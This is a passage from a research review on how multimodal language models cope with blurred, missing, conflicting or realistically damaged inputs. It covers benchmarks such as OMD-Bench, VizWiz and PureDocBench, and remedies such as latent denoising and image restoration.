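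Zhao and colleagues also attacked the video, so their study is one of the few to test attacks, ordinary damage and missing inputs on the same models. The attacks changed at most 3.3% of the language models' correct answers but at least 40% of CAV-MAE's. The language models were affected much less by the attacks than by blur and noise, but it seems more likely that the attacks failed to find the harmful changes than that the models can resist them. In Malik and colleagues' tests, an ordinary LLaVA model collapsed under a similar attack budget.

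### Missing altogether or missing in part

An input can also drop out temporarily. In *MuteBench*, Zheng, Kan and colleagues (2026) compared this with complete loss, testing six networks that combine medical signals, such as heart and brain recordings, on nine datasets. None of the six is a language model. For complete loss, they dropped each channel with a probability of 20% or 50%. For partial loss, they blanked out stretches of every channel until 20% or 50% of it was gone. They scored the networks by AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking).

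Removing whole channels did more harm than leaving gaps in every channel on seven of the nine datasets, even though both procedures removed a similar share of the data. On sleep recordings, the six networks' performance fell by 0.067 on average when half of the channels were missing, and by 0.028 when half of each channel was. One likely reason is that the gaps fell at different times in different channels. If five channels are each blank half of the time, all five are blank together only about 3% of the time, so another channel can usually cover a gap. In a dataset with two channels, both are blank about a quarter of the time, and gaps did slightly more harm than missing channels. But gaps also did more harm in one set of 12-channel heart recordings, so this can't be the whole explanation.

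Zheng and colleagues used diffusion, an image-generation technique, to fill in the missing parts of heart recordings. This raised average AUROC by up to 0.038 when the recordings had gaps, but lowered it by up to 0.028 when whole channels were missing. The program filled in each channel using only data from that channel, so it had no data to use when the whole channel was missing.

It is only a hypothesis that these results apply to language models. Most of the "modalities" in MuteBench are single channels of one kind of measurement, such as the 12 leads of a heart recording, and overlap far more than a photograph and a caption do. The networks had also trained on signals with the same pattern of loss as the test, whereas a chatbot may not be prepared for a user who forgets to attach a photograph.

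In *Towards Unified Vision-Language Models with Incomplete Multi-Modal Inputs*, Fang, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed 30% of the frames from videos and 30% of the words from the accompanying text. Most of the systems they tested are networks for one task, such as finding the video that matches a description. X-Pool, a network for that task, ranked the right video first for 46.9% of complete descriptions and 27.5% of incomplete ones. They also tested BLIP-2, an older multimodal model that contains a language model. With the incomplete inputs, its accuracy fell from 67.2% to 36.8% on questions about the order of events, and from 79.8% to 49.6% on descriptive questions.

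These losses are very large. Neighbouring video frames are usually similar, so one would expect a model to cope with losing some of them. The missing words may have caused much of the loss, since a question without its key noun may have no answer, but the main experiments removed frames and words together, so their results can't separate the two effects. Fang and colleagues' method, which estimates the missing pieces from the remaining frames and words, raised BLIP-2's score on the order of events to 49.0%, recovering about 40% of the loss.

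### Inputs that disagree

If a model does worse without video than without sound, the video may have contained more of the answer, or the model may have neglected the sound. Ordinary accuracy figures can't distinguish these explanations, because the inputs in natural recordings are rarely equally informative.

The *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (OMD-Bench) deals with this by starting with equally informative inputs. Its designers chose 27 subjects, such as a barking dog, thunder or someone playing the guitar, that people can recognise from video, sound or a written description alone. They checked this with human annotators, who recognised the real recordings and descriptions in 94.5% of cases from video, 94.4% from text and 93.1% from sound.

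They then wrote 255 questions that require a model to recognise the subject and then recall a fact about it, such as the number of strings on a guitar. Each question has five options: the right answer, three answers that would be right for other subjects, and a statement that the evidence is insufficient. Each question appears in eight versions, covering every combination of intact and replaced inputs. A replaced input is clear but shows one of the other 26 subjects. Using one set of real recordings and one set of generated ones gives 4,080 test cases.

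This design allows a causal claim because two versions of a question can differ only in whether the text describes a guitar or a dog. If a model answers the guitar question correctly in one version but not the other, the replaced text caused the change. People recognise the subjects about equally well from each input, so a larger effect for text is hard to attribute to the text containing more of the answer.

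The table gives the average accuracy of ten models that answered directly, using the generated recordings. Results with real recordings were almost the same.

| Inputs that still show the original subject | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Video, sound and text | 90.0 |
| Video and text | 89.3 |
| Sound and text | 83.9 |
| Video and sound | 70.5 |
| Text only | 79.6 |
| Video only | 68.7 |
| Sound only | 36.4 |
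| None (the right response is nearly always to abstain) | 52.6 |

Text had the most influence. Replacing it lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, even though the other two inputs, video and sound, still agreed with each other. Replacing the video lowered accuracy by 6.1 points, and replacing the sound lowered it by 0.7. The difference in effect between text and sound was statistically significant for all ten models, and the difference between text and video was significant for six.

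The designers give two possible reasons for the influence of text: the models are built around language models, and the descriptions are short narratives that may contain cues beyond the subject's name. Models may not recognise the inputs equally well, even though people do. So the experiment shows that text had the largest effect on these answers, but not that the models would prefer every kind of text. Lee and colleagues found that such preferences can depend on the order of the inputs, which is another reason for caution.

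### Is sound harmful?

OMD-Bench's designers also calculated Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among the inputs that contributed to it. For each input m, the Shapley value is

φ(m) = sum over S of w(S) × [ v(S with m) − v(S) ]

where S is any set of the other inputs and v is the accuracy when only the inputs in that set are intact. The weight w(S) is 1/3 if S is empty or contains both of the others, and 1/6 if it contains one. From the averages in the table, text comes to 26.9 points, video to 14.7 and sound to −4.2. Seven of the ten models had a negative value for sound, and the designers conclude that sound actively harms most models.

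This conclusion goes too far. When at least one other input is intact, intact sound raises average accuracy in every comparison, by 0.7, 1.8 and 4.3 points. The negative value comes entirely from comparing sound only (36.4%) with no intact input (52.6%). Those two figures measure different abilities, because a model has to identify the subject when only the sound is intact but abstain when nothing is.

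A model that abstains well when everything is wrong therefore gets a lower value for sound. Gemini 2.0 abstained most reliably in that condition and had the lowest value, −24 points. VideoLLaMA2 hardly ever abstained and had the highest, 14 points. This does not change the ranking of text, video and sound, because the same 52.6% enters all three calculations with the same weight. The models made poor use of sound, but the evidence that it harmed them is weak.

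### What the answer options contribute

The answer options also make the conflicts easier to resolve than they look. When two inputs are replaced, each replacement is drawn separately, so the three inputs usually show three different things. Someone who sees a dog, hears thunder and reads about a guitar has no reason to believe one input over the others. Yet the annotators almost never judged abstaining to be correct in these cases. They looked for the option with the most support from the inputs, and the list evidently seldom included answers matching the dog or the thunder, so they could pick the only option that matched any input.

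Accuracy fell sharply when the designers removed the answer options and asked two versions of the Qwen3-Omni model to answer in their own words. With all inputs intact, accuracy was about 66%, compared with about 90% with options. With two inputs replaced, it was about 6%, compared with about 66%. As the designers argue, this is evidence of how much the options help. But with two inputs replaced and no options, there is often no way to tell which subject the question is about, so a person would do badly too.

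The open-ended answers also complicate the claim that text dominates. When only the text was replaced, accuracy fell by about 20 points, much as before. But when only one input was intact, accuracy was lowest if that input was the text (0.8% to 4.3%), whereas with answer options it had been highest. A model that followed only the text would have been most accurate in that case. The influence of text on these two models therefore depends on what the other inputs show and on whether the models choose from options or write their own answers.

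### Confidence and abstention

The models' confidence fell much more slowly than their accuracy. The designers measured confidence as the probability that a model gave to the option it chose. For Gemini 2.5, confidence was 99.7% with all inputs intact, 98.5% with two replaced and 96.9% with all three replaced, while accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5% and then 60.0%. The confidence of Uni-MoE-2, an open model, fell further, from 91.8% to 68.1%.

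When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, confidence stayed close to 100% in most of them, whatever the state of the inputs. This may partly be an effect of how confidence was measured. Once a model has written a paragraph in favour of option B, "B" is almost certain to come next, even if the paragraph is based on the wrong input.

The models abstained more often as more inputs were replaced, so they were somewhat sensitive to the conflict. But they abstained too often when an answer was available and too rarely when there was none. With two inputs replaced, Gemini 2.0 abstained in 43.8% of cases and the annotators in 1.2%. With all three replaced, it abstained in 81.4%, more than any other model but still less than the annotators' 97.6%. VideoLLaMA2 abstained in only 5.0% of cases with two inputs replaced and 14.9% with all three replaced. None of the ten models had both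 few needless abstentions and many necessary ones.

Reasoning made Gemini 2.0 answer more often in both conditions. It abstained in 24.2% of cases with two inputs replaced, which is closer to the annotators' rate, but in only 50.8% with all three replaced, which is much further from their rate. The designers' examples suggest that models given three unrelated inputs often invented a story to connect them and rarely checked whether the inputs agreed.

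### Reliance on one input

In these experiments, which input dominates depends on the task and on the other inputs available. Video frames outweigh subtitles for reading charts, video outweighs sound for naming events, and a written description outweighs both video and sound in OMD-Bench. Sound has the least influence wherever it competes with video in a language model. Both studies that included sound tested VITA 1.5, and in both it used sound less well than a version of VideoLLaMA 2 did. When only the sound was intact in OMD-Bench, VITA 1.5 answered 31.0% of the questions correctly and VideoLLaMA 2 answered 51.4%.

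Neglecting an input can look like resilience, as Chandhok and colleagues argued for images. Noise in the sound lowered the fine-tuned VITA's accuracy on Kinetics50 by only 0.3 points, which would look excellent in a test that damaged only the sound. But VITA made almost no use of the sound, and its accuracy fell by 40 points when the video was damaged instead. CAV-MAE lost 13 points when the sound was damaged and only 22 when the video was. Because it used the sound, it was more sensitive to noise there, but it could also rely on the sound when the video was damaged.

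The OMD-Bench results complicate Li and colleagues' proposal that defences should exploit information present in more than one modality. The models had two correct inputs against one wrong description and still lost almost 20 points. Redundant information helps only if the model has learned to use it, which is why some developers train models with inputs randomly removed.

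## Evidence from real photographs and practical uses

Researchers created most of the input damage tested so far. The results therefore predict failures in practical use only if that damage resembles what people and cameras produce.

### Photographs taken by blind people

VizWiz is a phone app that lets blind people photograph something and ask remote helpers about it. In *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) studied 39,181 of these photographs. Users sent 83% of them with a question and the rest to get a description. The photographers couldn't check their pictures, so the collection includes many that a sighted person would have retaken.

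Five paid workers examined each photograph. They either described it in a sentence or marked it unrecognisable, then ticked any flaws they saw: blur, too much light, too little light, bad framing, obstruction or wrong rotation. Bad framing meant part of a necessary item was outside the picture. Obstruction meant a finger or another unintended object hid part of the scene. A label counted if at least two workers chose it.

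By this rule, 55.6% of the photographs were badly framed, 41.0% were blurred, 17.5% needed rotating and 3.6% had an obstruction. Yet Chiu and colleagues also report that only 51.6% had any flaw, which is fewer than were badly framed. The two-vote rule probably explains this discrepancy. If two workers tick bad framing and two others tick "no flaws", the photograph receives both labels, and the 51.6% excludes every photograph labelled "no flaws".

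Obstructions, such as a thumb over a receipt, are therefore rare but serious. Workers could not recognise the content of just over 40% of the obstructed photographs, compared with 14.8% of all photographs. Bad framing, which also removes part of the relevant content, is about 15 times as common as obstruction, yet none of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C resembles it. Flaws also tend to occur together, whereas synthetic benchmarks mostly apply one at a time.

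Chiu and colleagues found an early sign that artificial damage can be a poor guide to real damage. They rated photographs with five image-quality programs, some developed on artificially distorted pictures. The ratings of recognisable and unrecognisable photographs overlapped so much that none of the programs could separate the two groups. This may be because natural flaws differ from artificial ones, or because a photograph can look bad and still be recognisable.

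### What models make of flawed photographs

In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 1,859 VizWiz photographs of household products and checked all 7,436 captions by hand. A caption had to identify the product, brand and variety, so "grilled chicken" for fried chicken counted as wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct captions.

| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
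|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 729 | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| One flaw | 460 | 82.8 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 48.3 |
| Several flaws | 670 | 69.4 | 66.9 | 36.1 | 27.8 |
| All flawed | 1,130 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 36.1 |

GPT-4.1 was about 12 points ahead of the two open models on photographs without flaws, but 31 to 39 points ahead on flawed ones. A test using only such flawless photographs would have greatly understated the difference for a blind user. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

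These errors were avoidable in principle, because Garg and colleagues kept only photographs in which they could identify the product themselves, sometimes after searching online. Given one badly framed photograph of a 12-pack of Sprite Zero, all four models filled in the missing brand with a plausible guess. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three called it Pepsi.

The selection also limits what the percentages mean. It excludes photographs too poor for anyone to identify the product, so the results don't show whether models abstain when they should. It also excludes most photographs with mild flaws, since at least four of the five workers had to agree that a flaw was present. Too few photographs had an obstruction for a separate analysis.

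Natural photographs show which kinds of damage occur, how often, and in what combinations. But without an undamaged copy of the same picture, nobody can measure how much the damage lowered accuracy. GPT-4.1's gap of 23.6 points between sound and flawed photographs comes from different pictures of different products. Of the sound photographs, 46% showed a product with a rounded label and no large panel of text, compared with 25% of the flawed ones. Garg and colleagues found that rounded labels had little effect, but the two sets may differ in other ways that do matter.

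Comparisons between flaws have the same weakness. GPT-4.1 identified 57.3% of the products in photographs that were blurred and rotated, but 63.6% in those that were also badly framed. Bad framing is unlikely to have helped, so the difference probably comes from chance or from which products were in each group.

The collection happens to contain two nearly identical photographs of a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, both blurred and rotated 90 degrees. All four models failed when half of the "M" was outside the frame, but three succeeded when the whole letter was visible. This comparison is close to a controlled experiment on partial damage, but it covers only one product.

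### Documents photographed again

According to *Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026), collections of documents photographed in everyday conditions also lack clean originals. Researchers can solve this by photographing clean pages. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) does this for 1,475 pages and also adds simulated damage to each, so it can test directly whether simulated damage predicts the effect of real damage.

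Its benchmark, PureDocBench, measures how accurately models convert an image of a page into text, formulas and tables, and averages the three results into a score out of 100. The simulated damage covers ageing, binding, photocopying, compression, poor lighting and distortion. For the real versions, the researchers used phones to photograph prints, photocopies and screens, or took screenshots and put them through social-media compression.

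Across 58 models, simulated damage lowered the score by an average of 3.34 points, while real capture lowered it by 11.61. Stronger simulated damage would have lowered scores further, so this difference alone doesn't discredit simulation.

| Model | Clean | Simulated damage | Real capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | 87.16 | 79.40 | 69.08 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 79.97 | 79.11 | 75.73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.15 | 71.73 | 61.59 |
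| Kimi K2.6 | 72.32 | 69.95 | 68.02 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 each lost about 2.4 points on pages with simulated damage, but on real captures GPT-5.6 Sol lost 12.6 points and Kimi K2.6 only 4.3. Stronger simulated damage would not necessarily have revealed this difference. TeleOCR, a specialist document reader, scored highest on clean pages, while Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from sixth on clean pages to first on real captures.

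Simulated damage was a better guide to differences between groups of models than between individual models. General-purpose models lost less than specialist systems that work in several stages, both under simulated damage (1.84 points against 5.17) and under real capture (9.30 against 14.23). A buyer could use a simulated test to choose a type of system, but not to choose between two similar models.

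*CC-OCR V2* (2026), which tested 17 models on documents captured under varied conditions, similarly found that models with comparable overall accuracy often failed in different ways. Developers can reduce the losses. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) reports a loss of 7.84 points on PureDocBench's real captures, compared with 15.04 for the previous version. Both figures come from the developer, and the benchmark is public, so developers can use it to guide their work.

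PureDocBench includes clean versions of its degraded pages for comparison, but it does not reflect how often different pages and defects occur in practice, because a language model generated the pages and the researchers chose how to capture them. The captures also mostly affect whole pages, so they provide little evidence about local damage, such as a finger covering one number.

### Medical images

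In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) used both simulated and real damage. They took 200 images each from brain MRI, chest X-rays and OCT scans of the retina, half of them showing disease, and added noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation. Weak versions left the image usable, while strong ones were meant to make a diagnosis impossible.

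On unaltered images, average accuracy was 64.5% for MRI, 60.2% for OCT and 60.4% for X-rays. Weak damage lowered these figures by 3.3%, 9.1% and 10.5% in relative terms. Guessing would be right half of the time, so the X-ray drop of about six percentage points removed more than half of the models' advantage over guessing.

The models flagged only 19.4% of the ruined MRI images, 12.8% of the OCT scans and 11.5% of the X-rays. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 62.9% of the MRI images with strong noise when it could answer freely, but only 5.1% when it had to fill in a fixed structure. Developers who require structured output may therefore suppress warnings that users need.

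A separate set of photographs of the back of the eye contained real damage, and the models checked these for diabetic retinopathy. Most models were less accurate on the partly obscured photographs than on the clear ones. MedGemma, a medical model, had the largest fall in accuracy, at 41%, but it also flagged 78% of the photographs that were too poor to assess. Recognising an unusable photograph therefore seems to be a different ability from interpreting a partly obscured one.

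Cheng and colleagues consider these results similar to those for simulated damage. But the real photographs came from a different kind of imaging and showed a different disease, so the study cannot show whether simulated damage predicts the effect of real damage on the same task.

### Driving questions without a picture

As with the sound in video clips, a model can seem resilient to image damage because it makes little use of the image. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested this with DriveBench, a set of questions about scenes from real roads. They gave 12 models clean images, completely black images, and images with 15 kinds of simulated damage, including water splashes, objects on the lens and failed cameras.

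GPT-3.5 scored the answers for correctness, coherence and explanation. On questions about what to do next, GPT-4o scored 75.8 with clean images, 75.4 on average with damaged ones and 73.2 with black ones. On questions about what would happen next, the corresponding scores were 51.3, 49.9 and 49.1. GPT-4o thus kept about 95% of its clean-image score when the images were black.

GPT-4o was not typical on every task. With black images, seven of the 12 models kept at least 90% of their planning score, but only four kept that much of their prediction score. These percentages compare scores and don't count plausible answers. Qwen2-VL-72B's prediction score fell from 49.4 to 5.6. The model may have relied on the images more than GPT-4o did, or it may have declined to answer, which this scoring could penalise.

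Multiple-choice questions give no credit for a fluent explanation, but some models still did as well without the image. On questions with three options about how an object was moving, GPT-4o chose correctly 59.0% of the time with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 50.0% in both conditions. The questions gave the object's position and the camera that saw it, which can be enough for an informed guess. People answered 93.3% of these questions correctly with clean images, and damage to the images reduced their accuracy considerably.

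When Xie and colleagues mentioned the image damage in the question, GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 kinds of damage, by up to 14.3 points. Models more often replied that they could not tell from the image. These replies counted as errors, although in a car they may be safer than a lucky guess. A stable score under simulated damage is therefore weak evidence that a system would be safe with a dirty lens.

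### Compressed models and misleading labels

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) also used simulated damage to test models small enough to run on phones or in vehicles. It compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, with the much smaller SmolVLM2-500M. Erol applied a single, fairly mild blur to 100 images on which both models had answered correctly. Each model then answered correctly on 97% of them.

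The test gives no good evidence for Erol's further suggestion that compression made Qwen more sensitive to blur. Erol bases this on an uncompressed version, which scored 97% on both the clean and the blurred images. But the compressed version started at 100% only because Erol had selected images that it answered correctly.

Another of Erol's findings comes from clean images but matters more for damaged inputs. On 2,000 visual questions, the compressed Qwen model's average confidence was 99.9%, but only 55.6% of its answers were correct. An app that asked for a new photograph whenever this confidence fell below, say, 90% would never have asked for one.

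Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 models on natural and artificial images whose content was difficult or misleading rather than damaged. The natural images were the ImageNet-A photographs and 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading printed or handwritten label attached. The artificial images either had wrong words laid over them or came from an image generator.

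Versions of CLIP trained against attacks, including FARE, correctly classified 34.2% of ImageNet-A and 31.6% of the mislabelled objects, less than ordinary CLIP in both cases. The ImageNet-A result agrees with the earlier results for FARE, and the other result shows a similar weakness when the writing in a photograph contradicts what the photograph shows. Training against attacks lowered accuracy on these real photographs, but the results don't show how it affects blurred or partly covered ones.

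### Errors in deployed systems

As part of their study, Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people about apps such as Be My AI and Microsoft's Seeing AI. One respondent said her app identified canned pears as canned peaches, to which her husband is very allergic. Another reported that an app gave names of medicines completely different from those on the packet. The accounts don't establish whether a flawed photograph caused either error, since models also misread clear ones.

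To show that damage to a photograph caused such an error, an investigator would need the photograph, the model's answer and the product itself, and preferably a clear photograph of the same product. The original photograph and the answer are usually in private logs or on the user's phone. Photographs of medicines and household items are also sensitive, so companies have good reason not to publish them.

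Many errors are probably never logged as errors. More than half of the respondents said they rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person. Only six of the 86 were very or extremely confident that they would know why a photograph wasn't good enough. A user who notices a mistake can report that the app named the wrong medicine, but often can't report that the label was blurred or partly outside the picture. The number of published incidents is therefore a poor measure of how often damaged inputs cause harm.

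## Trials of remedies: redundancy, restoration and down-weighting

Some researchers have tried redundancy training, as Li and colleagues' survey proposed. They train models on information that the image and the text share, so that either can stand in for the other if one is damaged. Others repair the damaged input, give it less weight or ignore it. Redundancy training and repair have both raised scores on damaged images, but much of the gain also appears on clean ones.

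### Training on shared information

*Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (Ryan, Ip and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about "sknuks", which makes sense next to a photograph of a skunk because the picture contains the same information as the misspelt word. Training sets contain few such cases because their makers tend to put the answer only in the image, to force models to look at it.

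The method first measures how much information about the answer the two inputs share. The information that an input x gives about an answer y is

i(x; y) = h(x) − h(x | y)

where h(x) is how surprising the input is, in bits, and h(x | y) is how surprising it is to someone who knows the answer. The shared information is

r = min( h(image), h(text) ) − min( h(image | y), h(text | y) )

and whatever else the image provides, i(image; y) − r, is unique to the image.

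Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, and knowing it lowers the image's surprise from 10 bits to 9. The image then provides one bit, enough to determine the answer. If the text has a surprise of 6 bits with or without the answer, r is 6 − 6 = 0, and the bit is unique to the image. If adding a caption that describes the picture raises the text's surprise to 12 bits, or 11 given the answer, r is 10 − 9 = 1, and the bit counts as shared.

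A program called the Multimodal Interaction Gate estimates these quantities for each training example and selects those where the image's unique information is the largest part. The model writes captions for the selected examples, up to a chosen share of the dataset, and then trains on the images with the captions added to their text. The gate skips examples whose answer depends on combining image and text. In a dataset of humorous videos, captions for such examples had added information unique to the text instead of shared information.

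The measure can be positive even when the added text reveals nothing about the answer. If the text is random letters, with 12 bits of surprise whether or not one knows the answer, r is again 10 − 9 = 1. This may explain why random text raised the measured shared information by 31% on the test set of Hateful Memes, a dataset for detecting hate speech. Captions from the small SmolVLM model raised it by 50%, and captions from a much larger Qwen model raised it by 88%.

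The gate works only for tasks with a fixed set of answers. For general-purpose models, Ryan and colleagues left it out and added the Qwen model's captions to 25% or 50% of about 984,000 training examples, picked effectively at random. Their main experiments therefore test added captions without the gate or models captioning their own data.

They then damaged the inputs of the GQA question set at five levels of severity, adding noise to the images and inserting, deleting or replacing random characters in the questions. The table gives approximate accuracy in per cent, calculated from the published relative changes and averaged over the five levels. Each pair compares training without added captions to training with captions on 50% of the examples.

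| Model | Clean inputs | Noisy image | Damaged question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM 256M | 29.8 → 31.1 | 28.3 → 30.3 | 13.9 → 16.1 |
| SmolVLM 500M | 31.7 → 28.9 | 30.1 → 26.3 | 19.0 → 18.4 |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 39.7 → 39.7 | 37.9 → 38.9 | 25.0 → 24.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 4B | 33.3 → 35.8 | 33.3 → 35.9 | 15.5 → 16.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 37.2 → 38.3 | 36.1 → 37.2 | 16.8 → 17.5 |

Captions helped four of the five models on noisy images, by 1.0 to 2.6 points, but three of those four showed most or all of that gain on clean images too. When the questions were damaged, every model lost more than a third of its accuracy, with or without the captions. The training thus did little for misspelt questions like the one in the skunk example.

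One reason may be that the GQA questions came without captions. "The elephant is in front of what?" doesn't contain the answer, so the text can't replace a noisy image. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the training made models depend less on the image, which can look like resilience. For example, the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model trained with 25% captions rose by 9.2% from clean images to the noisiest ones, which counts as excellent stability. But that was a rise from 28.6% to only about 31%, compared with 33% on the noisiest images for the same model trained without captions.

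Their most prominent result is an average 38.3% reduction in visual errors across the three SmolVLM models on HallusionBench, a test with misleading images and questions. In the largest model, errors attributed to the image fell from 349 to 156, but errors attributed to both inputs rose from 275 to 404. Total errors fell by only 8%, from 688 to 631, so the training mostly replaced one type of error with another.

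On the hate-speech task, stability under image damage tended to rise with the share of captioned examples, but it collapsed when every example had a caption. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a model also needs examples in which the inputs don't overlap. The effect on reading differed between models. When half the examples had captions, accuracy on undamaged TextVQA images fell from 38.4% to 25.3% for the smallest model but rose from 51.5% to 54.2% for the 4-billion-parameter one.

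### A second encoder can add a weakness

A second source of information doesn't help a model that relies on the wrong one. In Robust-LLaVA, Malik and colleagues fitted LLaVA with two vision encoders that processed the same photograph, each with its own projection layer into the language model. The table gives caption scores on COCO.

| Encoders | Clean | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 126.5 | 12.4 |
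| FARE-4 alone | 117.9 | 61.1 |
| Robust-LLaVA-G's encoder alone | 110.4 | 93.2 |
| Robust-LLaVA-G's encoder and CLIP | 125.9 | 18.1 |
| Robust-LLaVA-G's encoder and FARE-4 | 116.8 | 64.8 |
| Robust-LLaVA-G's and -H's encoders | 108.9 | 94.4 |

The scores under attack are higher here than in the main comparison because this attack was weaker. Adding CLIP to the robust encoder raised the clean score by 15.5 points but cut the score under attack from 93.2 to 18.1. Under attack, each pair of encoders scored close to its less robust member.

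The language model received vectors from both encoders, with no signal to ignore either. It had also been trained on clean images, where CLIP's vectors are more informative. The pair's score on clean images suggests that the model learned to rely mainly on CLIP's vectors, so an attacker only had to corrupt those.

A selector that used the robust encoder under attack and CLIP otherwise might combine their strengths. But it would have to distinguish attacks from other kinds of damage, such as fog, where CLIP was much better. Malik and colleagues tested the pairs only on clean and attacked images, and without a selector. Using two encoders also provides only limited redundancy, because a thumb covering the total in a photo hides it from both.

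### Repairing internal features

A developer can train the language model to recover damaged image vectors instead of adding a source. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* does this by damaging the vectors only during training. The method mixes random noise into 10% of the image vectors after the projection layer, mostly those for the most salient patches. It replaces another 2%, mostly from less salient patches, with a single "mask" vector that contains nothing about the image.

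A small extra network is trained to reproduce the vision encoder's clean output for the altered patches from the language model's internal state halfway through its layers. Training uses three losses. The first compares each recovered vector with its clean original, and the second compares the similarities between patches. The third penalises a recovered vector that resembles the originals of other patches more than its own. The extra network is not used when the model answers questions, so it does not slow the answers.

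In tests with severe noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage, the method improved LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL on all 11 benchmarks. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-VL on GQA with digital damage, from 52.6% to 61.0% accuracy. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 60.2% to 64.6%, so about half of the gain was specific to damaged images.

The results for reading text are less encouraging. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on TextVQA.

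| Images | Ordinary training | Latent denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.8 | 83.7 |
| Weather | 70.9 | 73.0 |
| Digital damage | 58.9 | 60.5 |
| Noise | 34.1 | 36.5 |
| Blur | 33.9 | 35.9 |

The method added about two points in every condition, including the clean one, but severe blur still lowered the model's score by 48 points. The model became slightly better at reading in general but hardly more resistant to damage. The general improvement extended to real photographs in VizWiz, where accuracy rose by between 0.8 and 3.4 points in the three models tested.

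None of these tests hid part of an image. The masking during training comes closest to the thumb on the receipt, but it mostly hid unimportant patches, while the thumb hides the most important ones. Masking does seem useful, since leaving it out lowered scores on 14 clean benchmarks by 3.7% on average, compared with 1.9% for leaving out the noise. A useful next test would be whether masking more of the salient patches helps a model use what remains visible or only teaches it to guess.

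### Redrawing the damaged picture

In *Robust-U1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model draw a clean version of the picture before it answers. They started with BAGEL, which can both interpret and generate images, and trained it in three stages. In the first stage, it learned to restore damaged images from ImageNet-C.

In the second stage, the model produced several versions of each image and received two rewards for their quality. One is a structural similarity score, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas of the new image and the original. The other compares the two images' CLIP vectors, to preserve the overall meaning. In the third stage, the model learned to answer questions using both the damaged and the redrawn image, so that it could consult one when the other was unclear.

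On R-Bench, a benchmark of realistic image damage, the overall score rose from BAGEL's 0.577 to 0.740. About 70% of this increase came from captions, whose average score rose from 0.45 to 0.80. The caption gain was slightly larger under mild damage than under severe damage, so the model may have learned to write captions that suit the benchmark as well as to extract more from damaged images. Multiple-choice accuracy rose by 6 points and accuracy on open questions by 8.

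Tang and colleagues also tested a version without the redrawn image. It scored 0.662, achieving about half of the full version's improvement over BAGEL, so a good part of the gain came from the additional training and not from restoration.

They also applied severe synthetic damage to three sets of ordinary questions, and called it "adversarial" although no attacker optimised it. On MMMB, Robust-U1 lost 1.6 points and BAGEL lost 3.4. On RealWorldQA, which uses photographs of real scenes, the losses were almost equal, at 5.4 and 5.6 points. Robust-U1 was about four points more accurate than BAGEL on those photographs whether or not they were damaged.

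On R-Bench, LLaVA with an encoder trained against attacks by the FARE method scored 0.372, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has no special defence, scored 0.485. The two systems use different language models, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of attack training, but it is no evidence that such training helps against realistic damage.

### Evidence or invention?

Like any other processing, redrawing can't add information about this particular receipt. The shape of a blurred digit still affects the surrounding pixels, so a restoration program may make it legible again. But a total hidden under a thumb can only be guessed or worked out from the visible prices. The redrawn picture may look equally sharp in both cases.

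One of Tang and colleagues' examples shows how restoration can go wrong. The models were asked which way the vehicle ahead was travelling, and the correct answer was left. BAGEL redrew the picture incorrectly, described the restored scene as having no vehicle in the middle of the road, and answered "straight". Robust-U1 drew a vehicle facing left and answered correctly. Tang and colleagues also warn that without the CLIP reward, the model tends to produce images that are "visually coherent but semantically erroneous".

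That reward offers little protection against a wrong digit. Receipts for 86 and 36 have much the same overall meaning, so their CLIP vectors are probably very similar. The structural score averages over the whole image, so a digit covering a thousandth of it can change the score by only about 0.002. The redrawn images are also of modest average quality, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 21.5 decibels. This corresponds to a typical error of about 21 steps out of 255 per colour value, which improves on BAGEL's 49 but doesn't guarantee that small print is correct.

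*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) found the same problem in a general image-editing model. The model sharpened low-resolution pictures convincingly, but some of the restored texture appeared to be invented. The study describes this as closer to rewriting an image from prior knowledge than to restoring it exactly.

Restoring images only when necessary reduces needless inventions. *CLEAR* instructs its model to call a restoration tool only if damage hides details that the answer requires. This is sensible for blur, but when a total is covered, the rule calls for restoration even though the result must be a guess. The instructions then ask for an answer without mentioning abstention.

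Another option is to describe the damage in words and leave the picture as it is. *Robust-R1* (2025) trains a model to state the type and strength of the damage and its likely effect before answering. In the vehicle example, the model reported compression and darkness, noted that these could obscure the direction of travel, and still answered "straight". Its overall score on R-Bench was 0.502, only slightly above Qwen2.5-VL-3B's. But describing the damage doesn't add false details to the picture, and a system could use the description to decide when to abstain.

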